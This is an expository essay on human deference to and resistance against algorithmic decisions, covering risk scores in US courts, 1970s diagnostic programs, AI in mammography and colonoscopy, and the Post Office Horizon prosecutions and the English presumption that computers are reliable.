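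### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Judges now use risk scores at bail hearings and in sentencing. One of the best known comes from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker, Northpointe, kept its formula secret. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned this when he refused probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

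Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it, and that he was being judged by the behaviour of other people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, saying that he could check the facts about himself that had gone into the program, most of which came from public records or his own answers. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

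The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. It also required any report containing a score to warn the judge that the formula is secret and that some studies had found the scores might overstate the risk posed by minority defendants.

These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who relied heavily on the score can nearly always cite the crime and the defendant's record as reasons instead. The right to check the facts is also narrow. Loomis could have corrected a wrong date of birth, but he could not show that the program gave his age too much weight because, like the applicant at the loan counter, he didn't know how many points each answer carried.

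### Promised gains and Kentucky bail

Supporters of risk scores hoped the scores would keep many people out of jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they compared lenient judges with strict ones who had similar cases. They estimated that following the algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that the simulated decisions also reduced racial disparities. Stevenson and Cox compare the estimate to Hart's claim in 1923 that scoring could halve parole violations.

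The estimate assumes that judges do what the algorithm recommends, but judges in Kentucky could refuse. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. A judge who departed from the default had to give a reason. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. More defendants missed court or were rearrested. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for differences between regions.

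In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with moderate scores. In later work, she found that a recommendation of leniency influenced judges independently of the information in the score. She suggests that a judge's decision to release someone who then commits a violent crime is easier to defend if a formula recommended it.

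Elsewhere the results have been mixed. Carly Will Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers (2025) compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county introduced a score. After the change, judges released more people without money bail and fewer people stayed in jail. Violent reoffending did not rise, though other offences may have risen slightly. This is a gain, but a much smaller one than the New York estimate.

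Researchers have also run randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score. In a Wisconsin trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' behaviour, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who saw the assessment's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but the Wisconsin result suggests that judges would often have made the same decisions anyway. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a newer trial in Utah that gave judges recommendations in randomly chosen cases. It notes that a judge who requires no cash bail does not always free the defendant, so a score may change bail orders more than it changes who is in jail.

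Judges are sometimes right to override a risk score. *Man and machine* describes research on 62 judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a weak predictor of whether someone would miss court or reoffend. The better judges may have picked out more useful information, but with so few judges this is only suggestive.

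### Virginia judges and young defendants

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep low-risk people out of prison. From 2002, judges across the state received risk scores for many people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud, along with a recommendation of punishments other than prison for those who scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, compares sentences before and after the change, and defendants on either side of the cutoff.

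The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no firm evidence that reoffending fell, and judges used the scores less over time. One reason was that judges continued to give young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised their scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they think young people are less to blame.

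This weakens estimates such as the one from New York. A researcher who assumes that judges care only about risk will count each lenient sentence for a risky 19-year-old as an error, even if the judge knew the risk and thought a long sentence unjust. The problem is less serious for bail decisions, because bail judges have narrower aims than sentencing judges, but it remains. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the Virginia study's estimate that if judges had followed the score strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young people would have received longer sentences relative to others. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing.

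### Ignoring the score or changing the answers

Statistics show that judges depart from scores, but researchers had to go into courts to find out how. The sociologist Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) describes judges and prosecutors who paid little attention to the scores in their files, and some who openly criticised them. Some probation and pretrial officers changed their answers to the scoring program's questions until it produced the score they thought a defendant deserved.

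A judge who rejects a recommendation may have to give a reason, but an officer who overrides the score by adjusting an answer leaves no trace, and everyone appears in the file to have followed the score. Anyone who later used such files to check the score's accuracy would partly be measuring the officers' judgement. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Christin and Sarah Brayne, who studied the police, argue that the new tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it.

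Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes simpler resistance in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk instrument for sentencing. The legislature had ordered the instrument in 2010, and courts began using it in 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials, and some judges called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Counties had their own customs about what reports a judge should see before sentencing, some judges had received little information about the instrument, and the state's sentencing commission had altered it after years of public opposition. Pruss thinks these circumstances, rather than fear or distrust of algorithms, explain why judges ignored it. The instrument was also only advisory, so judges could ignore it without penalty.

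## Why did doctors resist diagnostic computers?

Doctors in the 1970s could ignore diagnostic computers as freely as Pennsylvania's judges later ignored their risk instrument, even though two programs matched or beat experienced doctors in tests. University researchers, many of them doctors, built these programs and then had to persuade their colleagues to use them. Nobody had installed the programs to restrain doctors whom outsiders distrusted.

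### Abdominal pain in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal, who had trained as a surgeon, led a group at the University of Leeds that worked on sudden abdominal pain. The problem is common and has few likely causes, and an operation often reveals the cause. A patient may have appendicitis and need surgery soon, or may have "non-specific" pain that goes away by itself.

The program calculated how likely each of seven conditions was, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It needed to know how often patients with each condition had each symptom. In one trial Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, took these rates from the records of 600 earlier patients. If appendicitis and non-specific pain are the only two possibilities, one step of the calculation is

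new odds of appendicitis = old odds × (share of appendicitis patients with the symptom ÷ share of non-specific patients with it)

De Dombal's first trial had 85 patients with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific pain, so the starting odds of appendicitis were 0.57 to 1, or a 36 per cent chance. Suppose the pain has moved to the lower right in 70 per cent of appendicitis patients and 20 per cent of the others (these two rates are invented). For a patient with this symptom, the odds are 3.5 times higher, about 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance.

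The program then repeated the step for the next symptom. If that symptom had the same rates, the chance rose to 87 per cent. But the program treated the two symptoms as independent. If patients who had one nearly always had the other, it counted the same evidence twice, and the true chance was closer to 67 per cent.

During 1971 de Dombal's group ran the program on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds and kept the results from the doctors treating them. The program diagnosed 91.8 per cent of the patients correctly. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent of cases, even though senior doctors often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors recognised 75. The surgeons also operated on more than twenty patients who turned out not to need surgery, whereas following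 the program would have led to six such operations. The program could not have diagnosed eight of the patients, because their conditions, such as a perforated cancer, were not on its list.

The doctors improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from having to record facts in the form the computer needed.

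*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a much larger study, also found improvements. It compared periods before and after eight centres installed the program, and covered more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent, and the rate of unnecessary operations fell by almost half. Because the form and feedback came with the computer's advice, the comparison cannot separate their effects. If the form produced much of the improvement, a hospital could have kept the form and done without the computer.

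### MYCIN's prescriptions

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its makers wrote down specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. One rule applied if a patient had a bloodstream infection with no other known source, the laboratory had grown bacteria from a part of the body that is normally sterile, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. MYCIN then concluded, with a strength of 0.7, that they were *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium. The 0.7 expressed an expert's confidence on a scale up to 1. Unlike the Leeds figures, it did not come from counting patients. If a second rule pointed to the same bacterium with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN combined them:

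0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases, and the researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a student. Eight outside specialists then rated their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

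| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most raters accepted the prescription, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 | 7 |
| Worst-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the result supports only the claim that it prescribed about as well as specialists. The test also began after somebody had examined the patient and decided what belonged in the summary. The experts disagreed with one another and rejected more than a third of even the top-rated prescriptions. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN down. Because the experts disagreed so often, a doctor who disagreed with the program could usually find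 a specialist who did too.

### What the ward would have had to change

Using either program took work. Someone had to fill in a form for de Dombal's program, and a doctor consulting MYCIN had to type answers to a long series of questions, which could take half an hour. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as running only in a research setting, and it never went into routine use.

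Marc Berg, a Dutch sociologist who had also trained as a doctor, thought there was a more basic difficulty than typing. In *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997) he argued that a formal tool works only if the people around it become more uniform, by using the same words for the same findings and collecting the same facts at the same point. In the Leeds trial, for example, the program produced no diagnosis for two of the 304 patients because the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Doctors on a ward usually treat a patient, see what happens and reconsider what the earlier findings meant, rather than gathering all the facts before they decide.

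Berg found that such tools could work when staff changed their routines and the builders settled for a narrower tool. This fits the Leeds results better than the idea that doctors simply rejected computers, since de Dombal's program handled one complaint and his colleagues trained doctors to describe it consistently.

The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years from the late 1980s in laboratories that built expert systems, programs like MYCIN that apply specialists' rules. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she described how the builders treated knowledge as something to extract in interviews, often with a single expert, whom they rarely watched at work. The systems therefore tended to omit what experts did but couldn't explain. Forsythe also found that when doctors didn't use a finished system, its builders tended to blame the doctors, much as Fair, Isaac's veterans blamed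 stubborn lenders. She shows convincingly that the builders misunderstood their users, but she could not show that doctors would have adopted systems designed with a better understanding of them, because few such systems existed for comparison.

Doctors also resisted because of legal risk. A doctor who followed bad advice from a program would still be responsible for the harm, and if a doctor rejected good advice, the patient's lawyer might find the printout. Lenders had Regulation B, which recognised properly built credit scores, but no law gave similar protection to doctors who followed a computer. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications, cost and acceptance by practising doctors among the questions they had left open.

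Doctors could also refuse to use the programs. The sociologist Eliot Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that legally supported control over its own work set medicine apart from other occupations. A bank executive could order clerks to apply a cutoff, but a hospital manager in 1975 had no comparable power over how a surgeon diagnosed appendicitis. The Leeds group did not ask for such power, comparing their program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor may disregard, and objecting to the idea that the program made diagnoses.

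Professional pride does not explain all of this resistance. In a 1981 study by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, American doctors most wanted a program that could explain its advice, and thought it less important that the program never make a mistake. Caution about the early results was also reasonable, since a program fitted to patients in Leeds might do worse elsewhere. That argument became much weaker for abdominal pain after the eight-centre study of 1986, but the National Health Service still did not require its hospitals to use the program.

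### Formulas that hospitals could not refuse

Doctors in the same period did adjust their work to calculations that they had far less reason to admire. From October 1983 Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed sum for each patient. The sum depended on the patient's *diagnosis-related group*, a category that put together patients who cost about the same to treat. Robert Fetter and John Thompson at Yale University had devised the groups to help hospitals examine their own use of resources. In outline,

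payment = hospital's base rate × weight of the group

Suppose a hospital's base rate is $3,000 and the weight for an operation is 1.0 without complications and 1.6 with them. The hospital gets $3,000 for a patient without complications, whether she stays four days or twelve. Her surgeon can keep her for twelve, but the hospital will probably lose money and its managers will want to know why, so the formula has authority over her stay even if the surgeon thinks it is nonsense.

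Average stays for Medicare patients fell in the first years of the scheme. Hospitals also learned to adjust what they recorded, since recording a complication in this example brings in another $1,800. Leemore Dafny, in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), studied a 1988 rule change that raised payments for the better-paid categories. Hospitals moved more patients into them but showed little sign of treating those patients more intensively. Probation officers who adjusted their answers to a risk questionnaire did something similar, though they had no money at stake.

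Severity scores for intensive care allow a closer comparison, because people used them both to judge hospitals and to advise doctors. William Knaus and his colleagues at George Washington University developed APACHE, which uses points for age, chronic illness and measurements such as temperature and blood pressure to estimate a patient's chance of dying. Their 1986 study of 5,030 patients at 13 hospitals found that one hospital had 41 deaths when 69 were predicted, and another had 58 per cent more deaths than predicted. Intensive care units in the United States and Britain later joined schemes that compared their death rates in this way, and units with a bad ratio of actual to predicted deaths had to explain it.

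Knaus also helped to lead a trial that gave predictions to individual doctors. *A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (1995) covered 4,804 people in five American hospitals. Doctors in one group received estimates of their patients' chances of survival, and a nurse helped to find out what the patients wanted. These doctors did not write orders against resuscitation any sooner, and their patients spent no less time in intensive care before they died. Similar mathematics mattered more to units that had to account for their results than to these doctors, who were free to ignore the estimates.

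### Radiologists and AI

Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina watched radiologists use an earlier generation of AI tools in three departments of a large American hospital. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), they report that the tools often contradicted the radiologists' first opinions without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the results into account, after working out for themselves what the tool might be responding to. Those who looked for breast cancer or estimated children's bone age generally kept to their own view. All three departments had bought the software, so the purchase is weak evidence of how much it influenced diagnosis.

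AI had a more definite role in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, staff used the AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram in the second group, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists are in short supply, so health services had a clear reason to want such a system.

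According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may include tumours that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not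 designed to show that it was better.

A radiologist still read every mammogram and could still call any woman back. But a 44 per cent cut in readings means about 1.1 per woman instead of two, so for most women the score removed the second reader, without any radiologist deciding this case by case. A second radiologist who might have spotted something never saw the image, so there was no second judgement to overrule. The trade-off was probably a good one for the women in the trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, notes that the randomised evidence of better detection comes from one country and one AI system, and it does not support using AI without a radiologist.

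### Does working with AI weaken doctors' skill?

A doctor's freedom to disagree is worth little if she can no longer do the task without help. Four Polish clinics provided the first direct evidence on whether doctors lose this ability. In late 2021 they introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. As part of a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

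In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all of them. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The gap remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

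The cause is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the patients differed somewhat between the periods. Poland also suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people off their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

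In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill and called the Polish result an early signal.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures in the table count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

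| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and their results after it was removed did not differ significantly from their original results. However, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained about a year and a half of practice by then, which could hide some loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are more informative. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

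Other research is more reassuring than the Polish study. An observational study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the finding. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over that long a period anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked early training with AI to better performance later, but they compared only six doctors.

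Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two main studies. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect help from AI may look less carefully on days without it, then recover the habit once the AI is permanently removed. If so, the loss is temporary only in clinics that stop using the AI.

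The same possibility complicates the trials that favour AI. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using AI. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent of patients with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. AI appears beneficial if only the two later figures are compared. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does not show that AI made detection worse. But Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier trials may have overstated AI's advantage if the doctors in their comparison groups had already begun to rely on it.

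## How did English courts come to presume computers reliable?

Surgeons could check the Leeds program's diagnosis of appendicitis by operating, but a court cannot check an accounting record by going back to count the money. English law therefore once required anyone relying on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. It dropped that requirement in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. Over the next fifteen years, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran those branches over money that Horizon showed as missing.

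### Section 69

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 formerly restricted the use of computer-produced documents as evidence. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a party first had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

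Courts could accept slight proof that a computer was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills and said that courts would rarely need an expert. In 1997 the Lords allowed a reading from a breath-testing machine with a faulty clock. A lower court had excluded the reading, but the Lords held that the clock had not affected how the machine processed its data. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, quotes Lord Hoffmann's remark in that case that one needs "no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly.

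The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, proposed in 1995 to repeal section 69 and confirmed this in 1997. Christie lists its five objections:

- The section missed the main cause of inaccuracy, which the Commission took to be people entering wrong data.
- Advances in computing had made it harder to comply with.
- A party who had merely received a computer record from someone else could not vouch for the machine.
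- The section applied to a computer's own printout but not to an expert who had relied on a computer.
- The lower court's ruling on the breath-testing machine suggested that any malfunction, however irrelevant, would exclude the evidence. The Lords had removed this problem before the final report.

The Post Office had asked for the change. In July 1995 the head of its criminal law division told the Commission that section 69 was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and that courts should presume that the machine was in working order. In a second letter, in October, the Post Office (1995) explained that many subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, now did their accounts on a computer. If it prosecuted one of them, the defendant was often the only person who could confirm that the computer had worked. The Inland Revenue, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service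 and the Department of Trade and Industry also wanted repeal.

This was a real difficulty for an honest prosecutor, because a thief could block the evidence by staying silent. But it also meant that the Post Office had no independent knowledge of whether the branch's computer worked, yet was asking the courts to assume that it did.

Christie, a software tester and former IT auditor, argues that the Commission misread the few experts it cited, and two of the three main ones have confirmed that it misrepresented them. It quoted the Oxford lawyer Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are obvious at once or come from the data that people enter. Even if he was right, errors that people notice at once are unlikely to lead to a prosecution, so courts are more likely to see the rare faults that nobody noticed. Christie adds that his sources wanted judges to focus on whether computer evidence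 was reliable, while the Commission focused on whether to admit it.

Ministers accepted the Commission's advice. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Lord Williams of Mostyn told the Lords in July 1999 that section 69 served no useful purpose, and that certificates and court appearances by staff were thought to burden business. The Lords agreed without a recorded vote.

### What a defendant had to show

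The repeal left computers under an older rule, by which courts had presumed that watches, speedometers and traffic lights were working properly. The official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* explain that courts would presume the same of a computer system unless there was evidence that it might not have been working properly, in which case the party relying on the system would have to prove that it was.

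Under the presumption, the prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant only had to raise a doubt about the computer for the burden of proof to move back to the prosecution. But she needed some evidence to raise that doubt, and she had no access to the relevant records. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and an audit record of every keystroke in every branch, and a subpostmaster could see neither. She could ask the court to order disclosure, but she then had to explain what she was looking for. Without the log, she could say only that the figures were wrong, a claim that a guilty defendant could also make.

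Prosecutors could answer that Horizon handled millions of transactions correctly, but this was weak evidence that any particular shortfall was real. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account in every 10,000. The system is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it still produces 12 false shortfalls a year across 120,000 accounts. If theft causes another 12, half the shortfalls that investigators see are false. Because prosecutors choose their cases from among the shortfalls, a jury can learn very little about any one of them from the system's record across all accounts.

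### From a false balance to a debt

A fault discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how a false shortfall could arise. A subpostmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 when she had only £8,000, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found 112 such occurrences over five years. Most had been corrected, but only because somebody had noticed the repeated entries.

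Subpostmasters often could not trace a shortfall. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own total. If the count was lower, she could pay the difference or accept it as a debt to the Post Office. The screen had no option to dispute it, and she could not trade into the next period until she had completed the accounts. Some subpostmasters who could not pay entered Horizon's cash figure instead of the amount they had. This allowed them to open the next morning, but it was false accounting.

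The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" and for losses of every kind caused by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office treated any unexplained shortfall as a loss the subpostmaster had to repay, so it never had to show that money had actually gone missing.

The Post Office ran a helpline for people with accounting problems. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called it 91 times. Jo Hamilton, in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough, followed the helpline's instructions, and her shortfall of about £2,000 doubled. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. Hundreds of people were in fact complaining separately, but the apparent lack of other complaints looked like evidence against each caller.

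Castleton refused to pay, and the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In 2007 the High Court ruled against him and also ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. The Post Office charged Hamilton with theft, although its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge, and she repaid £36,000. No court tested Horizon's figures in her case, but her guilty plea seemed to outsiders to confirm that the system was right.

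### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over the branch at West Byfleet, in Surrey, in 2005 and had shortfalls from early on. She suspected her staff of stealing. Auditors visited in January 2008, found the branch £74,609.84 short and suspended her. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and in October 2010 a jury at Guildford Crown Court tried her for theft.

Misra's defence challenged the reliability of Horizon itself. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested how the system might have failed, but he had transaction records for only part of the period and lacked full access to Fujitsu's error records. Her lawyers asked the court more than once to halt the case over disclosure, and judges refused. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system far better than McLachlan could. Prosecuting counsel conceded that Horizon was not perfect, but argued that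 Misra would have noticed any fault serious enough to matter.

The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money. Nobody had found the cash, signs of unusual spending or anything incriminating at her home. He asked the jurors whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system which thousands of branches had used for years. They convicted her, and she was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for fifteen months.

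Days before the trial opened, the Post Office's criminal lawyers had received a Fujitsu document about a newly discovered fault, the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug. As Christie explains, the bug made a branch's accounts appear to balance while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which the subpostmaster was liable. Users could not detect it. The bug affected a new version of Horizon that Misra had never used, so it did not cause her shortfall, and no one has established what did. But it contradicted the argument that a subpostmaster would notice a serious fault, and nobody told her lawyers about it.

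The presumption was only part of the reason Misra was convicted. Both sides called experts and argued before the jury about whether Horizon worked. She lost that argument partly because the prosecution had the information that would have helped her. The presumption probably did more damage in cases like Hamilton's, where defendants saw no way to challenge the figures and pleaded guilty.

After the verdict a Post Office lawyer, Jarnail Singh, told colleagues he hoped it would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

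### How the presumption broke down

In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. Some of them formed a campaign with Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after refusing to accept Horizon's figures. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight to investigate the complaints. It dismissed the firm in 2015, after the firm had become critical.

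Bates and 554 others then sued. They had found a company to fund the case in return for a share of any winnings. No single subpostmaster could have arranged this for a dispute of a few thousand pounds. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million resisting them.

The first judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, in March 2019, held that the contract did not make subpostmasters liable for every shortfall that Horizon displayed. Before the second judgment, on the "Horizon Issues", the claimants' expert worked through thousands of Fujitsu's internal error records, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. In that judgment, in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff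 could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to claiming that the earth is flat. The parties had just settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case.

The civil ruling did not overturn any conviction. In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It upheld three others in which Horizon's data had not been essential to the prosecution. The court held that in the 39 cases the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon. The Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as "an incontrovertible loss" and proceeded as though the accused had to prove that no loss had occurred. The 1999 reform did not require this. Under the presumption as the official notes describe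 it, known faults should have put the burden back on the prosecution.

Appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. A television drama about Bates that January made the delay a political problem. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all together. Scotland passed its own act. Ministers accepted that some people who had stolen would probably be cleared too, because reviewing each case would have taken years.

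Counts of the victims vary. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports more than 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015 and about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The larger figure appears to include cases that public prosecutors brought using Horizon data. Far more people lost money without being charged. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that by 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87 per cent of the Horizon claims received. People with convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply.

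A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first volume, on the human cost and redress, in July 2025. It reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. Williams said in July 2026 that his final report was still some months away, and Rowe's account shows that it had not appeared by the end of November.

### Deference and concealment

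Many people involved in these cases trusted Horizon's figures because they could not check the software and had no obvious cause to doubt it. A local auditor who counted a till and found it short had no reason to know about Fujitsu's error log. An engineer told jurors that the system worked, and defence solicitors who had never handled a Horizon case advised their clients to plead guilty.

In his first volume, Williams found that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had known of bugs and had not mentioned them in his evidence to courts. The Post Office stopped using Jenkins as a witness, but those already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice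 until their appeals, seven years later. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Police were investigating 15 suspects by November 2026, and no court has yet decided whether anyone committed a crime.

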